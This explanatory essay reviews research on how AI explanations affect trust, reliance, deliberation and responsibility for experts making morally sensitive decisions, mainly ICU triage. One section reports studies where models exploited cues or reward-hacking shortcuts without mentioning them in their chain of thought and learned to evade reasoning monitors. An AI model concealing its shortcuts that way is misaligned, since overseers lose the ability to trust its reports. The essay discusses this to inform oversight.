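# What Explanations Do for Experts Who Work with an AI on Morally Sensitive Tasks

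## What does the question ask, and where did it come from?

Hospitals, courts, fire services and child welfare agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that trained people used to make alone. An AI agent here means a system that advises a person on a task or does part of it alongside them. Many of these agents come with explanations, which are short accounts of why the agent recommends or does one thing rather than another. Researchers in explainable AI build and test these explanations. Some study what explanations do for domain experts, people with training and experience in the task, such as nurses or judges, who may know little about AI. Experts can compare the AI's advice with their own judgement, but they do not always use that judgement well. Simkute, in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, describes experts who either rely on AI systems too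 much or refuse to use them.

Suppose two patients need intensive care and one bed is free. Both have severe symptoms and the same chance of survival. One is 52 and will probably need the bed for a week; the other is 67 and will probably need it for two. An agent recommends the younger patient, and a doctor has to decide. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) built a simulated hospital around choices like this one. They asked health care professionals to work there with an agent on triage, the sorting of patients by the care they will get.

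In *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) call a situation morally sensitive when its moral side is important enough to need more than ordinary decision-making. A morally sensitive task, then, is one whose decisions affect people's welfare, rights or values in such a way that competence alone does not settle what to do. The doctor with one bed faces such a task because the two patients are medically equal, and more medical skill would not help in choosing between them. In a 2020 letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publication service, the government described this situation as a distinct stage of a pandemic, at which triage on medical grounds no longer helps because it gives the same result for everyone. High stakes alone do not make a choice a moral one. A patient's life may also depend on whether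 a radiologist spots a bleed on a brain scan, and the scan may be very hard to read, but whether there is a bleed is a matter of fact, and a better radiologist will be right more often.

Neighbouring countries have settled it differently. In June 2020, Dutch doctors' organisations proposed that expected length of stay, then age, then a lottery could decide between patients with equal chances, while lifestyle, family situation and social status were to play no part (DutchNews.nl, 2020). Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2021), found no triage protocol that rested on international consensus. German lawmakers then adopted a rule that allowed only short-term chances of survival to count and, according to osna.fm, expressly ruled out age. An agent that preferred the younger patient for being younger would have followed the Dutch proposal and broken the German rule.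 The German rule is now void, as the Library of Congress reported in *Germany* (2025), but the court struck it down because the federal legislature had no power to make it, so the ruling did not settle the moral question.

Medical and moral matters are harder to separate than this makes it seem. Length of stay is a clinical forecast that a doctor can get wrong, but using it to choose between two people is a moral decision.

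### Five ways to explain the choice

A confidence explanation shows the doctor how confident the agent is in its advice, for instance by reporting that the advice was correct in 80 of 100 similar cases. When patients are tied, the doctor may well wonder what "correct" meant in those cases, since nobody can check afterwards who should have had the bed.

A feature attribution lists the facts that most influenced the agent's output, here length of stay and then age. It gives no reason why those facts should count, which is what the Dutch and the Germans disagreed about.

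A contrastive explanation gives the agent's reason for choosing one option over a named alternative. For example, the agent might choose the younger of two patients for a bed because their chances are equal and the younger will free the bed a week sooner. This kind of explanation requires an alternative, and when two patients need the same bed, the obvious one is the patient who wasn't chosen.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would differ if a fact were different. For example, the agent would have recommended the older patient if that patient had needed the bed for only five days. The doctor learns what change in the facts would reverse the agent's recommendation, but not whether that change should reverse it.

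A consequence explanation describes the possible good and bad results of each option. For example, if the younger patient gets the bed, the older patient goes to a general ward and may die there, but a third patient can have the bed in a week. If the older patient gets the bed, the younger one faces that risk instead, and the third patient waits longer.

The simulated hospital used the first three types. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed a "consequential" type only when they discussed their results, and for the narrower purpose of showing people what their own instructions to an agent would lead to later. All of these types can mislead if they are low in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. For example, an agent might cite length of stay when its output was actually based on age, and the doctor would then be disputing a reason that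 played no part.

### Four things an explanation might change

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on the agent. It can concern the agent's competence (capacity trust) or its ethical conduct (moral trust). A doctor may well believe that an agent forecasts survival accurately but doubt that it should have any say over who gets the bed. Reliance is behaviour, how far the doctor follows the agent's advice or leaves decisions to it. Researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow the agent where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. This definition fits the brain scan better than the decision about the bed. Deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against the options. Responsibility has a felt side, whether the doctor regards the outcome as hers to answer for, and a public side, whether the family, the hospital or a court holds her accountable.

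Trust, reliance, deliberation and a sense of responsibility do not necessarily rise or fall together. A doctor with twenty people in the waiting room may follow an agent she distrusts because she has no time to do otherwise. An explanation may raise her trust without changing her reliance if she had already reached the same decision. Or she might read that the older patient may die on the ward, consider that patient's claim for three more minutes, and then do what she would have done anyway. She has deliberated more, and perhaps feels the weight of the decision more, but a researcher who recorded only her choices would find no effect. In the triage study, some professionals said they trusted an agent that decided without them but felt little responsibility for its decisions.

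### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons. If a weapon selects its own targets and kills civilians, perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes this responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The phrase won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

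Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, and so is a doctor who clicks "confirm" under every recommendation. Such people affect the outcome, but they may lack the information, options or understanding to control it. The two philosophers build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. They extend the theory so that this process can include machines as well as human minds, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

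The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts had been different, a system that meets this condition would have behaved differently to match. Good results so far do not establish that a system meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, without error until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Similarly, a triage agent that always picked the patient with the thinner medical file might agree with the doctors for months without responding to any of the reasons they care about.

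Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand it, and it must be possible to trace what the system does to that person. The same person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what its effects may be, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Suppose the developers of a triage agent know its weak points but assume that doctors will catch its mistakes, while the doctors accept responsibility for who gets a bed but overestimate the agent. Neither group meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap.

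The account does not require a person to approve each decision, and the reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or lawmakers rather than the doctor on duty. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a hospital could tell its agent to favour wealthy donors and still have it perfectly under control.

Explanations matter here because, as van der Waa and colleagues argue, people without an accurate picture of how an agent reasons cannot tell when to step in and so cannot control it. But in their earlier paper on patterns, they write that an explanation may unintentionally bias the person who receives it, and so open the responsibility gap it was supposed to close.

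### Three ways to divide the work

How much the doctor needs to understand depends on which tasks are left to the doctor. A team design pattern is a reusable description of who decides, who advises and who may overrule in a team of people and agents. The triage study compared three of these patterns, and the last bed is assigned differently in each.

In data-driven decision support, the agent estimates each patient's chance of survival under every kind of care and recommends one, but the doctor decides. This pattern uses all three types of explanation. The contrastive explanation appears when the doctor is about to go against the advice, and gives the agent's reasons for recommending its option instead of hers. The agent needs no model of moral values because it makes no decisions. However, the doctor still has to make every decision herself, and the agent's advice may influence her without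 her noticing.

In dynamic task allocation, the agent keeps the ordinary patients, passes the morally sensitive ones to the doctor, and explains the division, which the doctor can overrule. If two patients compete for the last bed, the agent passes both to the doctor, along with a third who arrives while the bed is still in dispute. The agent has to recognise moral decisions but need not be able to make them. This requires less than full moral competence, but the method depends on it, because a case that the agent wrongly treats as routine never reaches the doctor unless she notices the error herself.

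In supervised autonomy, the agent decides alone, using values it elicited from the professional beforehand. The professional watches and may ask for explanations. She cannot intervene during a round, but she can change the values before the next one. Van der Waa and colleagues have in mind tasks such as missile defence, where people are too slow, or underground search and rescue, where the connection may fail.

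The agents used in the second and third patterns were simple enough to work through by hand. A patient scored 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. The professional then indicated in a questionnaire whether to favour patients by age, medical profession, gender and family situation, and each preference added or subtracted a quarter of a point. Patients with 2.5 points or more went to intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 went to the general ward. Someone with severe symptoms and all four preferences against them scored 2.0 and went to the ward, while someone with average symptoms and all four in their favour scored 3.0 and went to intensive care. The questionnaire included family situation as a ground for preference, although the Dutch proposal of June 2020 had excluded it.

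When two patients had the same score and one bed was left, the allocating agent referred both to the professional, while the autonomous agent gave the bed to whoever came first, a criterion the questionnaire had not asked about. So in the one case where medicine could not decide between patients, the autonomous agent applied its programmers' rule, which the professional had never endorsed. Whether this fails the tracking condition depends on whose reasons the agent should track. The allocating agent has a subtler problem. If the professional had chosen to favour parents and only one of the two patients had children, their scores would differ, and under the rule as van der Waa and colleagues describe it, the agent would not refer the decision to the professional.

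### How the question arose

The question came from researchers in the Netherlands at TNO, an institute for applied research, and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). The 2020 paper on patterns came first. It described four patterns, ranging from one in which a person makes every moral decision to one in which an agent makes them all. Van der Waa and colleagues thought the last pattern was impossible to put into practice with the technology of the time. The paper's scenarios involved surgical robots and surveillance drones, not triage, and it reported no experiment. It proposed explanation as a remedy for overload. A surgeon who takes over from a robot in the middle of an operation has not followed every step, so the robot has to supply the moral context. In the paper's example, a surgeon is about to repair a complication, and the robot reminds the surgeon that the repair may leave the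 patient with a quality of life that the patient had earlier said they did not want.

The pandemic provided a task for trying out such ideas with professionals. The sessions of the triage study took place in November 2020. According to a chronology in Officiële Bekendmakingen, that was also the month when the responsible minister sent parliament a second version of the Dutch protocol for triage on non-medical grounds. Seven health care professionals took part, for about two hours each. The sessions were exploratory and used interviews and thinking aloud rather than statistical tests. Under time pressure, the professionals hardly used the explanations, though they called them useful afterwards.

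Jasper van der Waa, the first author of both papers, received his doctorate from Delft in October 2022. His dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for human-AI collaboration* (2022), defines, builds and evaluates a core set of explanations that an agent can give to the people who work with it. His supervisors were Mark Neerincx and Catholijn Jonker (TU Delft, *Thesis defence J.S. van der Waa*, 2022), who had both co-written the paper on patterns. Neerincx later supervised Verhagen, whose *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) studies the problem in a burning building instead of a hospital. It tests agents that explain the possible consequences of a decision, the type of explanation that the triage study had only proposed.

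## What are explanations supposed to do for an expert?

Van der Waa and colleagues had their triage agents give explanations for several purposes, which varied with how the doctor and the agent divided the work. Other researchers have proposed further purposes. All of these researchers expect the expert to learn something from reading an explanation, and then to decide or act better than she would have without it. The purposes differ in what she has to learn and in what can go wrong.

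### What researchers expect

Researchers in explainable AI often claim that explanations calibrate trust, that is, bring a person's trust into line with how well the agent performs. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues made the simpler claim that people who can see the reasons for an agent's behaviour will trust it more and find it easier to coordinate with. When they tested this in a game where people and agents fetched coloured blocks together, explanations improved the players' experience but not always the team's performance. More trust helps only when people trust the agent too little. Van der Waa and colleagues show the doctor the agent's confidence so that she will rely more on good advice and less on weak advice. This can work only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Even if an agent that reports 80% confidence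 in every recommendation is right 80% of the time, the doctor still can't tell which fifth of its advice to reject.

Explanations may also expose errors, including the use of facts that the rules exclude. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of an agent that favours certain patients because of their marital status, although ethical guidelines prohibit this. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) similarly regard insight into an agent's workings as a debugging tool for correcting errors and preventing new ones. But the doctor can object to a forbidden fact only if she recognises it. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, whose software ranks a Black applicant, April, too low to be hired. The software may never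 use her race directly but may use her university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert will become suspicious only if he knows that the university is historically Black or that most of the neighbourhood's residents are Black.

When an agent passes some patients to a doctor and handles the rest itself, van der Waa and colleagues want its explanation to make her aware that a choice is a moral one. It might point out that two patients need intensive care and only one bed is free. She needs to know what is at stake, but not how the agent makes its calculations. Since the agent may overlook a moral question, they suggest that it should also explain why it kept a case. But the doctor would then have to spend time reading about patients who seemed routine, which the division of work was supposed to spare her.

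Explanations are also meant to help people control an agent while they can still change the outcome. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group, which held that people need to make informed choices early enough to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. An explanation helps with this if it lets the doctor predict what the agent will do and leaves her time to stop it. If she reads it after the patient has gone to the general ward, it is too late to help that patient, though it may help her with the next one.

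Afterwards, a family or a court may ask why the patient went to the ward. Baum and colleagues argue that someone who has weighed the system's reasons can later cite the considerations they thought justified their decision. To do this, the doctor needs reasons that she accepts and that mean something to the people asking; a family would learn very little from "Length of stay had the highest weight."

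Finally, an explanation may teach the expert how to instruct the agent next time, which matters most when the agent decides alone. Giving better instructions is hard even with the simple point system of the triage study. Suppose the expert asked the agent to favour patients under 60 and patients with children. A 40-year-old parent with average symptoms scores 2.5 points and goes to intensive care. The expert sees "has children" in the agent's explanation, decides that it should not count, and withdraws that preference. The same patient would now score 2.25 and go to the ward, as she intended. But the explanation of this case would not have warned her that a 40-year-old parent with mild symptoms would also drop, from 1.5 points to 1.25, and go home instead of to the ward.

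### Where one explanation can fail

Suppose a decision-support agent has learned from past cases to favor married patients. It recommends the general ward for an unmarried man who should go to intensive care, and it gives the doctor a feature attribution, a list of the facts that influenced the recommendation. Several things have to go right before that list can help.

An explanation can help only if the doctor reads it. She may not have time, or she may see no need because she had also thought of sending the patient to the ward. In the triage study, professionals most often asked for an explanation when the agent disagreed with them. If experts generally behave this way, they will pay the least attention to explanations when they and the agent are making the same mistake.

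The expert has to understand the explanation. She sees "marital status" on the list and assumes it stands for having someone at home who can look after the patient, which seems sensible to consider. The list includes no reasons, so she supplies her own.

The list has to be faithful to the process it describes. If married patients in the records also tended to be fitter, the method that produces the list may attribute the influence of marital status to fitness and leave marital status out. The triage study shows how far an explanation can be from the actual process. Ten people without medical expertise chose care for each simulated patient and rated how much each fact about the patient mattered to them. The decision-support agent recommended the option most of them had chosen, if a bed was available. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand from the ratings, so the explanations were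 faithful only to the extent that the raters knew what had influenced their choices.

The list also has to help the doctor judge whether the advice is right. Even if it correctly shows that marital status had some influence, the doctor does not learn whether the advice would have been different without it. The advice can also be wrong when every fact on the list is a proper one to consider, for example because someone entered the symptoms incorrectly.

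The expert also has to act on what she has learned. Checking advice takes effort, and she may defer to the agent even when she has doubts. In the triage study, the agent's advice came from the ten lay people, but professionals thought it represented what doctors generally decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best."

### Explaining and justifying

An accurate list that includes marital status would explain the recommendation by showing what caused it, but it would not justify sending the man to the ward. A colleague who knew nothing about how the agent arrived at its advice might still justify the decision by giving good medical reasons for it, though those reasons would not explain the agent's output.

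Baum and colleagues connect the two with a distinction from the philosophy of action. Normative reasons are facts that count for or against an action. Motivating reasons are the considerations on which someone acts, whether or not they are true. If someone eats spinach because they wrongly believe it is a good source of iron, the iron is their motivating reason but not a normative one. Baum and colleagues want AI systems to give their motivating reasons, meaning the information that led to the output and the part it played. An expert can then compare those with the normative reasons she recognises and spot where the system went wrong.

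Baum and colleagues use a disagreement to show how explanations could help. Herbert has put April among his top three candidates, and the software has left her out. His grounds are good but not conclusive. The software may have used relevant information he missed, or it may be biased. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so either choice is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that comparing track records may not help, because Herbert's may be no better or worse than the software's, and in hiring it is often hard to establish who was right.

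An explanation could show Herbert what kind of disagreement he has with the software. It may be a disagreement of fact, where he thinks April has more relevant experience than the others but the software has less on record for her. He can check her file. Or it may be what Baum and colleagues call a disagreement of relation, in which both sides accept the same facts but treat them differently. In their most elaborate example, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as a point against April's integrity. Herbert, whom they describe as a man of low moral character, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

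Herbert would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, but not whether the bribe had cancelled a reason in her favour, counted against her, or both. Baum and colleagues conclude that an explanation should give the role and strength of each consideration. This would help the doctor with one free bed. She may agree with the agent that the younger patient will need the bed for one week and the older for two, but deny that the difference should decide who gets it. A reason explanation would show her that this is where they disagree, but not who is right. Herbert could likewise read a perfect explanation and still hire April for her family's money. Baum and colleagues accept this because they want him to know what he is doing and so be responsible for it.

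The most serious objection is that a neural network, a program that computes its output from a very large number of learned numerical weights, may contain nothing that deserves to be called a reason. Any reasons given for its output would then be made up afterwards. Baum and colleagues reply that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify something far more complex, and we still accept them. They suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations in similar cases, and taking the reasons from that model. LIME, a common method for producing feature attributions, already works in roughly this way. In a later paper, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain their outputs by the systems' own reasons.

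The reply shows that such explanations are possible, but not that they will be faithful. A simple model that relied on fitness could match the recommendations of an agent that relied on marital status, as long as married patients were usually fitter. The doctor would then read an acceptable medical reason for a recommendation that was based on marital status. To rule this out, someone would have to compare the model with the agent on patients who are married but less fit, or fit but unmarried.

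The doctor needs a justification for the decision in front of her, and she or someone at the hospital also needs to know what is actually driving the agent's advice. The justification is what a moral decision needs most, and the doctor can check the facts and judge the argument for herself. An argument for giving the bed to the younger patient is equally strong whatever produced it. But in a close case there are respectable reasons on both sides, so a biased agent could find a good argument for whichever patient it favoured. An agent that favoured married patients could cite length of stay whenever the married patient would leave sooner, and the danger of the general ward whenever the married patient was frailer. Each recommendation would look defensible, even though the agent consistently disadvantaged unmarried patients.

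### The agent as a quasi-partner

In *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, Dorsch and Moll (2024) instead ask what would make an expert change her mind. They imagine two hikers who disagree at a crossroads in the mountains. One knows the terrain, and the other knows only the navigation technology. They argue that before the mountain expert gives way, she needs to hear her partner's reasons, how the partner's answer would change if things were different, and how confident the partner is. They want decision-support systems to supply reasons, counterfactuals and confidence levels too. A triage agent might recommend the general ward with 90% confidence because the patient's oxygen level is stable, and add that if the level were falling, its confidence in the ward would drop to 40% and it would recommend intensive care.

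Dorsch and Moll call this the theory of epistemic quasi-partnerships. "Epistemic" means that the partnership concerns knowledge, and "quasi" means that it is a useful fiction, since a machine cannot bear a partner's social responsibility. The theory competes with the view that people trust a system once they know how it produces its outputs. Dorsch and Moll object that people routinely trust machines whose workings they don't know, and that a statement of confidence can help someone without revealing any mechanism. They also reject making systems seem human, because this may raise trust by exploiting people's biases.

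Their evidence comes mainly from experiments in which people without training in machine learning guessed a stranger's income level from facts such as age, education and occupation. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, stating the model's confidence calibrated people's trust better than showing a graph of how much each fact influenced its prediction. Neither made people more accurate, because the model's confidence was low in the same cases that people were unsure about. In another, by Le and colleagues, people saw counterfactuals, such as that the model would have been much less confident if the stranger had been divorced instead of married. These improved accuracy and also led people to switch to the model's answer more often.

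Marital status is a useful clue for guessing someone's income, but in triage a counterfactual about marital status would reveal that the agent was using a forbidden fact. The reasons in these experiments are evidence that a prediction is true, and Dorsch and Moll say that the trust they have in mind is epistemic, not moral. Their proposal suits the forecast that a patient will need the bed for two weeks, but it is much less help in deciding whether he should be denied the bed because of that forecast.

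A more general objection is that an agent could talk like a sensible colleague, and so seem trustworthy, while giving bad advice. Dorsch and Moll hold that a good explanation improves trust calibration, but to keep their argument short they concentrate on whether it makes the system seem trustworthy. They can reply that experts have the knowledge to test what they hear, and that design can help. In a study by Ma and colleagues, people relied too much on the model's confidence when they saw it alone, but not when they saw it after making their own prediction. This reply is fair for forecasts, where the hospital can later compare the agent's confidence with patients' outcomes, but not for the choice between two tied patients. Dorsch and Moll also leave open whether it is ethical to raise people's trust in machines at all.

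### When a language model writes the reasons

Dorsch and Moll also assume that the machine cannot lie or deliberately mislead. But even if a language model has no intentions, it can write a fluent argument for almost any recommendation, and that argument may leave out what produced the recommendation.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested how often this reasoning mentions planted cues that point to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They trained models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, and gave high scores to the wrong answers. Afterwards, 88% of responses exploited a cue without mentioning it. When the researchers had first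 taught a model to acknowledge such cues, the figure was 6%, because the model mentioned them far more often. When they had first trained a model to resist the cues instead, it was 99%.

Pressure on the written reasoning can also make it less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which suggests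 that the penalty was responsible. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained worth reading, but when it mentioned none, that was now weaker evidence that it had taken none.

Neither experiment involved doctors or moral choices, but a hospital could easily make the same mistake. If it finds "unmarried" in an agent's reasoning and trains the agent to stop writing it, the word may disappear while the preference stays. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's report, thezvi writes that the released model's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often evade monitoring of that reasoning but then performs worse on hard tasks. That drop in performance may offer little protection in triage, since choosing between two tied patients takes hardly any calculation.

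One check does not depend on what the model writes. Baum and colleagues suggest that a suspicious Herbert could see whether the software gives similar ratings to candidates with otherwise similar profiles. A hospital could submit the same patient many times, half the time as married and half as unmarried, and compare the recommendations. It would have to run this test before the agent reached the ward, and the test would find only the preferences somebody had thought to test for.

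## How can the effects be measured when there may be no agreed right answer?

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps a radiologist by counting how many bleeds she spots with and without it. They cannot score a doctor's decisions about who gets the last intensive care bed this way, because there may be no agreed right answer. Instead, they record things such as trust, understanding and how often the doctor overrides the AI, or compare her decisions with guidelines and with her own values.

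### Whom to test, and on what

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide tests of explanations into three kinds. In application-grounded tests, domain experts do their own task, or a shorter or simpler version of it, and researchers check whether explanations improve the result. In human-grounded tests, people who need not be experts do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally grounded tests involve no people. Researchers choose a property they can calculate, such as how few facts a model uses, and take it as a sign that people would understand the model.

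The triage study with seven health care professionals was application-grounded, although the hospital was simulated. Two later Dutch studies of morally sensitive tasks were human-grounded. *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) had 21 people play the doctor in a similar simulation and excluded anyone who worked in or studied medicine. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) recruited 72 people from the researchers' university and personal contacts to supervise simulated firefighting robots. Most research on reliance in general also uses lay people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices.

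This division does not separate morally contested tasks from those that are only high-stakes. A test with radiologists reading scans and a test with doctors assigning the last bed would both count as application-grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, and they give fairness as an example. If so, doctors may most need explanations in the cases where researchers have the least to check their answers against.

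Some questions about a contested case do have right answers. In forward simulation, one of the human-grounded tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim list, people see a case and an explanation and predict the agent's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the output to be different. Two doctors who disagree about who should get the bed can both correctly predict which patient the agent will recommend. Researchers can therefore test whether doctors understand the agent without deciding whether the agent is right.

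### Questionnaires, quizzes, logs and interviews

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. Verhagen and colleagues used one with sixteen short items. Eight measure capacity trust, such as "skilled" and "reliable", and eight measure moral trust, such as "ethical" and "sincere". Participants rate the agent on each item from 0 to 7 or choose "does not fit". Someone who thinks a machine cannot be sincere will choose "does not fit" for that item, and the researchers average the remaining answers. A participant who rejects six of the moral items and rates the other two 6 gets the same moral trust score as someone who rates all eight 6.

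Trust scores are also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

To evaluate the explanations themselves, van der Waa and colleagues adapted the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire about how well an explanation helps someone understand causes. Professionals rated ten statements, including that they understood the explanations in the context of their work, found no inconsistencies between them and received them in time. A professional could sincerely agree with all ten about an unfaithful explanation, because a clear and consistent account of the wrong cause would seem just as good to her. A second list came closer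 to measuring deliberation, with statements that the explanations had made the professionals reason about how to make triage decisions and had mostly confirmed what they already knew.

Van der Waa and colleagues found no validated questionnaire on how much control people feel they have when working with an agent, so they wrote eight statements. They used the answers mainly to prompt interview questions, but also reported results for some of the statements. The two later studies combined similar statements into overall scores, but grouped them differently. Van den Bosch and colleagues used four to measure "moral load", the effort of applying moral principles. These covered feeling responsible for the patients, facing inconclusive guidelines, making choices one would be reluctant to make in real life, and feeling uncomfortable with some choices. Verhagen and colleagues included close equivalents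 of all four in their seven-statement control score. A rating of discomfort could therefore mean either that a doctor has lost control of events or that she has control and is taking the decision seriously.

Van den Bosch and colleagues found another ambiguity in their questionnaire. They meant the statement "my decisions have resulted in a good distribution of care" to measure control. But a participant might agree because the agent had distributed care well without her, or because she was thinking only of the patients she had handled herself.

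A quiz can show what people know rather than what they think they know. Verhagen and colleagues paused each firefighting task after five and ten minutes and asked eight multiple-choice questions, four about the situation and four about the agent. This is a standard way to measure situation awareness, meaning perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Participants had to say, for instance, how many victims they had rescued or what the robot would do next. They might also have to say when the robot leaves a decision to them. The correct answer was when the predicted moral sensitivity is above a threshold, and a participant could know this without knowing where the threshold was or what made a situation sensitive. Someone could answer every question correctly without considering whether it was right to risk a firefighter's life to save a victim's.

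Verhagen and colleagues measured responsibility by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible they held themselves and the agent for bad outcomes. They report the mean of the two ratings. Unless they reversed the rating of the agent before averaging, a person who took all the responsibility (7 and 1) and a person who gave it all to the agent (1 and 7) would both score 4. The ratings also cover only participants' own sense of who was responsible, not whom a court or a family would hold accountable.

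Computer logs do not depend on memory or self-knowledge. Verhagen and colleagues logged how often participants let the agent's division of decisions stand. But a participant who never overrules the agent may have read every allocation and agreed with it, or may not have looked. Some reliance also leaves no override to log. In *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinics, Karraz and Shahin (2026) hypothesize that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. In their example, an AI system detects 95% of lung nodules. When it reports none, a radiologist may look less carefully and miss a nodule that the system also missed, and the hospital will record the miss as human error. This example concerns a task with a right answer, but the same could happen with an agent that refers moral decisions to a doctor. When the agent handles a case itself, the doctor may assume that the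 case raises no moral question.

The triage study's main methods were interviews and thinking aloud. These can show that someone misread or skipped an explanation, which a score would not show. However, the experimenter sometimes asked the professionals why they were doing something, and that question may make a person deliberate. In an interview afterwards, they had to remember what they had been thinking, and they may never have known what influenced them. Van den Bosch and colleagues have the same worry about ratings given after the task. They suggest reconstructing the situation, having the participant decide again, and interviewing her about the decision.

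### Two rates of appropriate reliance

None of these instruments shows whether people follow the right advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that do. Both require a person to answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. Following the definitions reproduced in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), they are:

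- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the final answer is right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the final answer is right.

Imagine a radiologist who judges 100 brain scans with an agent's help:

| First answer | Agent's advice | Scans | Right in the end |
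|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 9 out of 15, or 60%. She ends with 83 right answers, compared with 75 on her own and 80 for the agent.

Suppose the agent now adds explanations that make its advice more persuasive, both when it is right and when it is wrong. She accepts 18 of the 20 good corrections but keeps only 5 of the 15 right answers that the agent disputes. Her relative AI reliance rises to 90% and her relative self-reliance falls to 33%. She still ends with 83 right answers, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had changed nothing.

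*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. People who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature attributions, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. A single score that pools cases of right and wrong advice can hide such differences. If an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, a person who follows it blindly scores 80%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a pooled score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

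The two rates have limits even when there are right answers. They leave out cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, 65 of the 100 scans here. Asking for a first answer may also change what people do next. Karraz and Shahin cite research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to commit to a judgement before seeing it. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of their 22 studies used a procedure with two or more steps, so participants in those studies may have been more critical than a doctor who sees the advice straight away.

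For the last bed, the same decisions can produce different rates, or none, depending on which choices the assessor thinks were right. Suppose a doctor decides ten cases of tied patients. The agent recommends the other patient every time, and she switches in six cases. A colleague who thinks the agent's recommendations were all right would put her relative AI reliance at 60% (6 of 10). Her relative self-reliance would be undefined, because by this colleague's standard her first choice was never right, which leaves nothing to divide by. A colleague who agrees with all her first choices would put her relative self-reliance at 40% (4 of 10) and find her relative AI reliance undefined. Someone who thinks either patient could rightly have had the bed cannot calculate either rate.

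The rates can still be useful for the forecasts used in such a decision, such as how long a patient will need the bed, at least for patients who get one.

### What can stand in for a right answer

Van den Bosch and colleagues replace the single right answer with several standards by dividing meaningful human control into three components. Subjective control is the person's experience of being in control. Normative control is the ability to make the team follow an outside authority's guidelines. Moral control is the ability to make the team act on the person's own moral values.

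The researchers measured subjective control with their questionnaire and by showing participants a random four of their sixteen patients again and asking how content they were with the decisions. However, a participant may be content with a decision she had no influence over.

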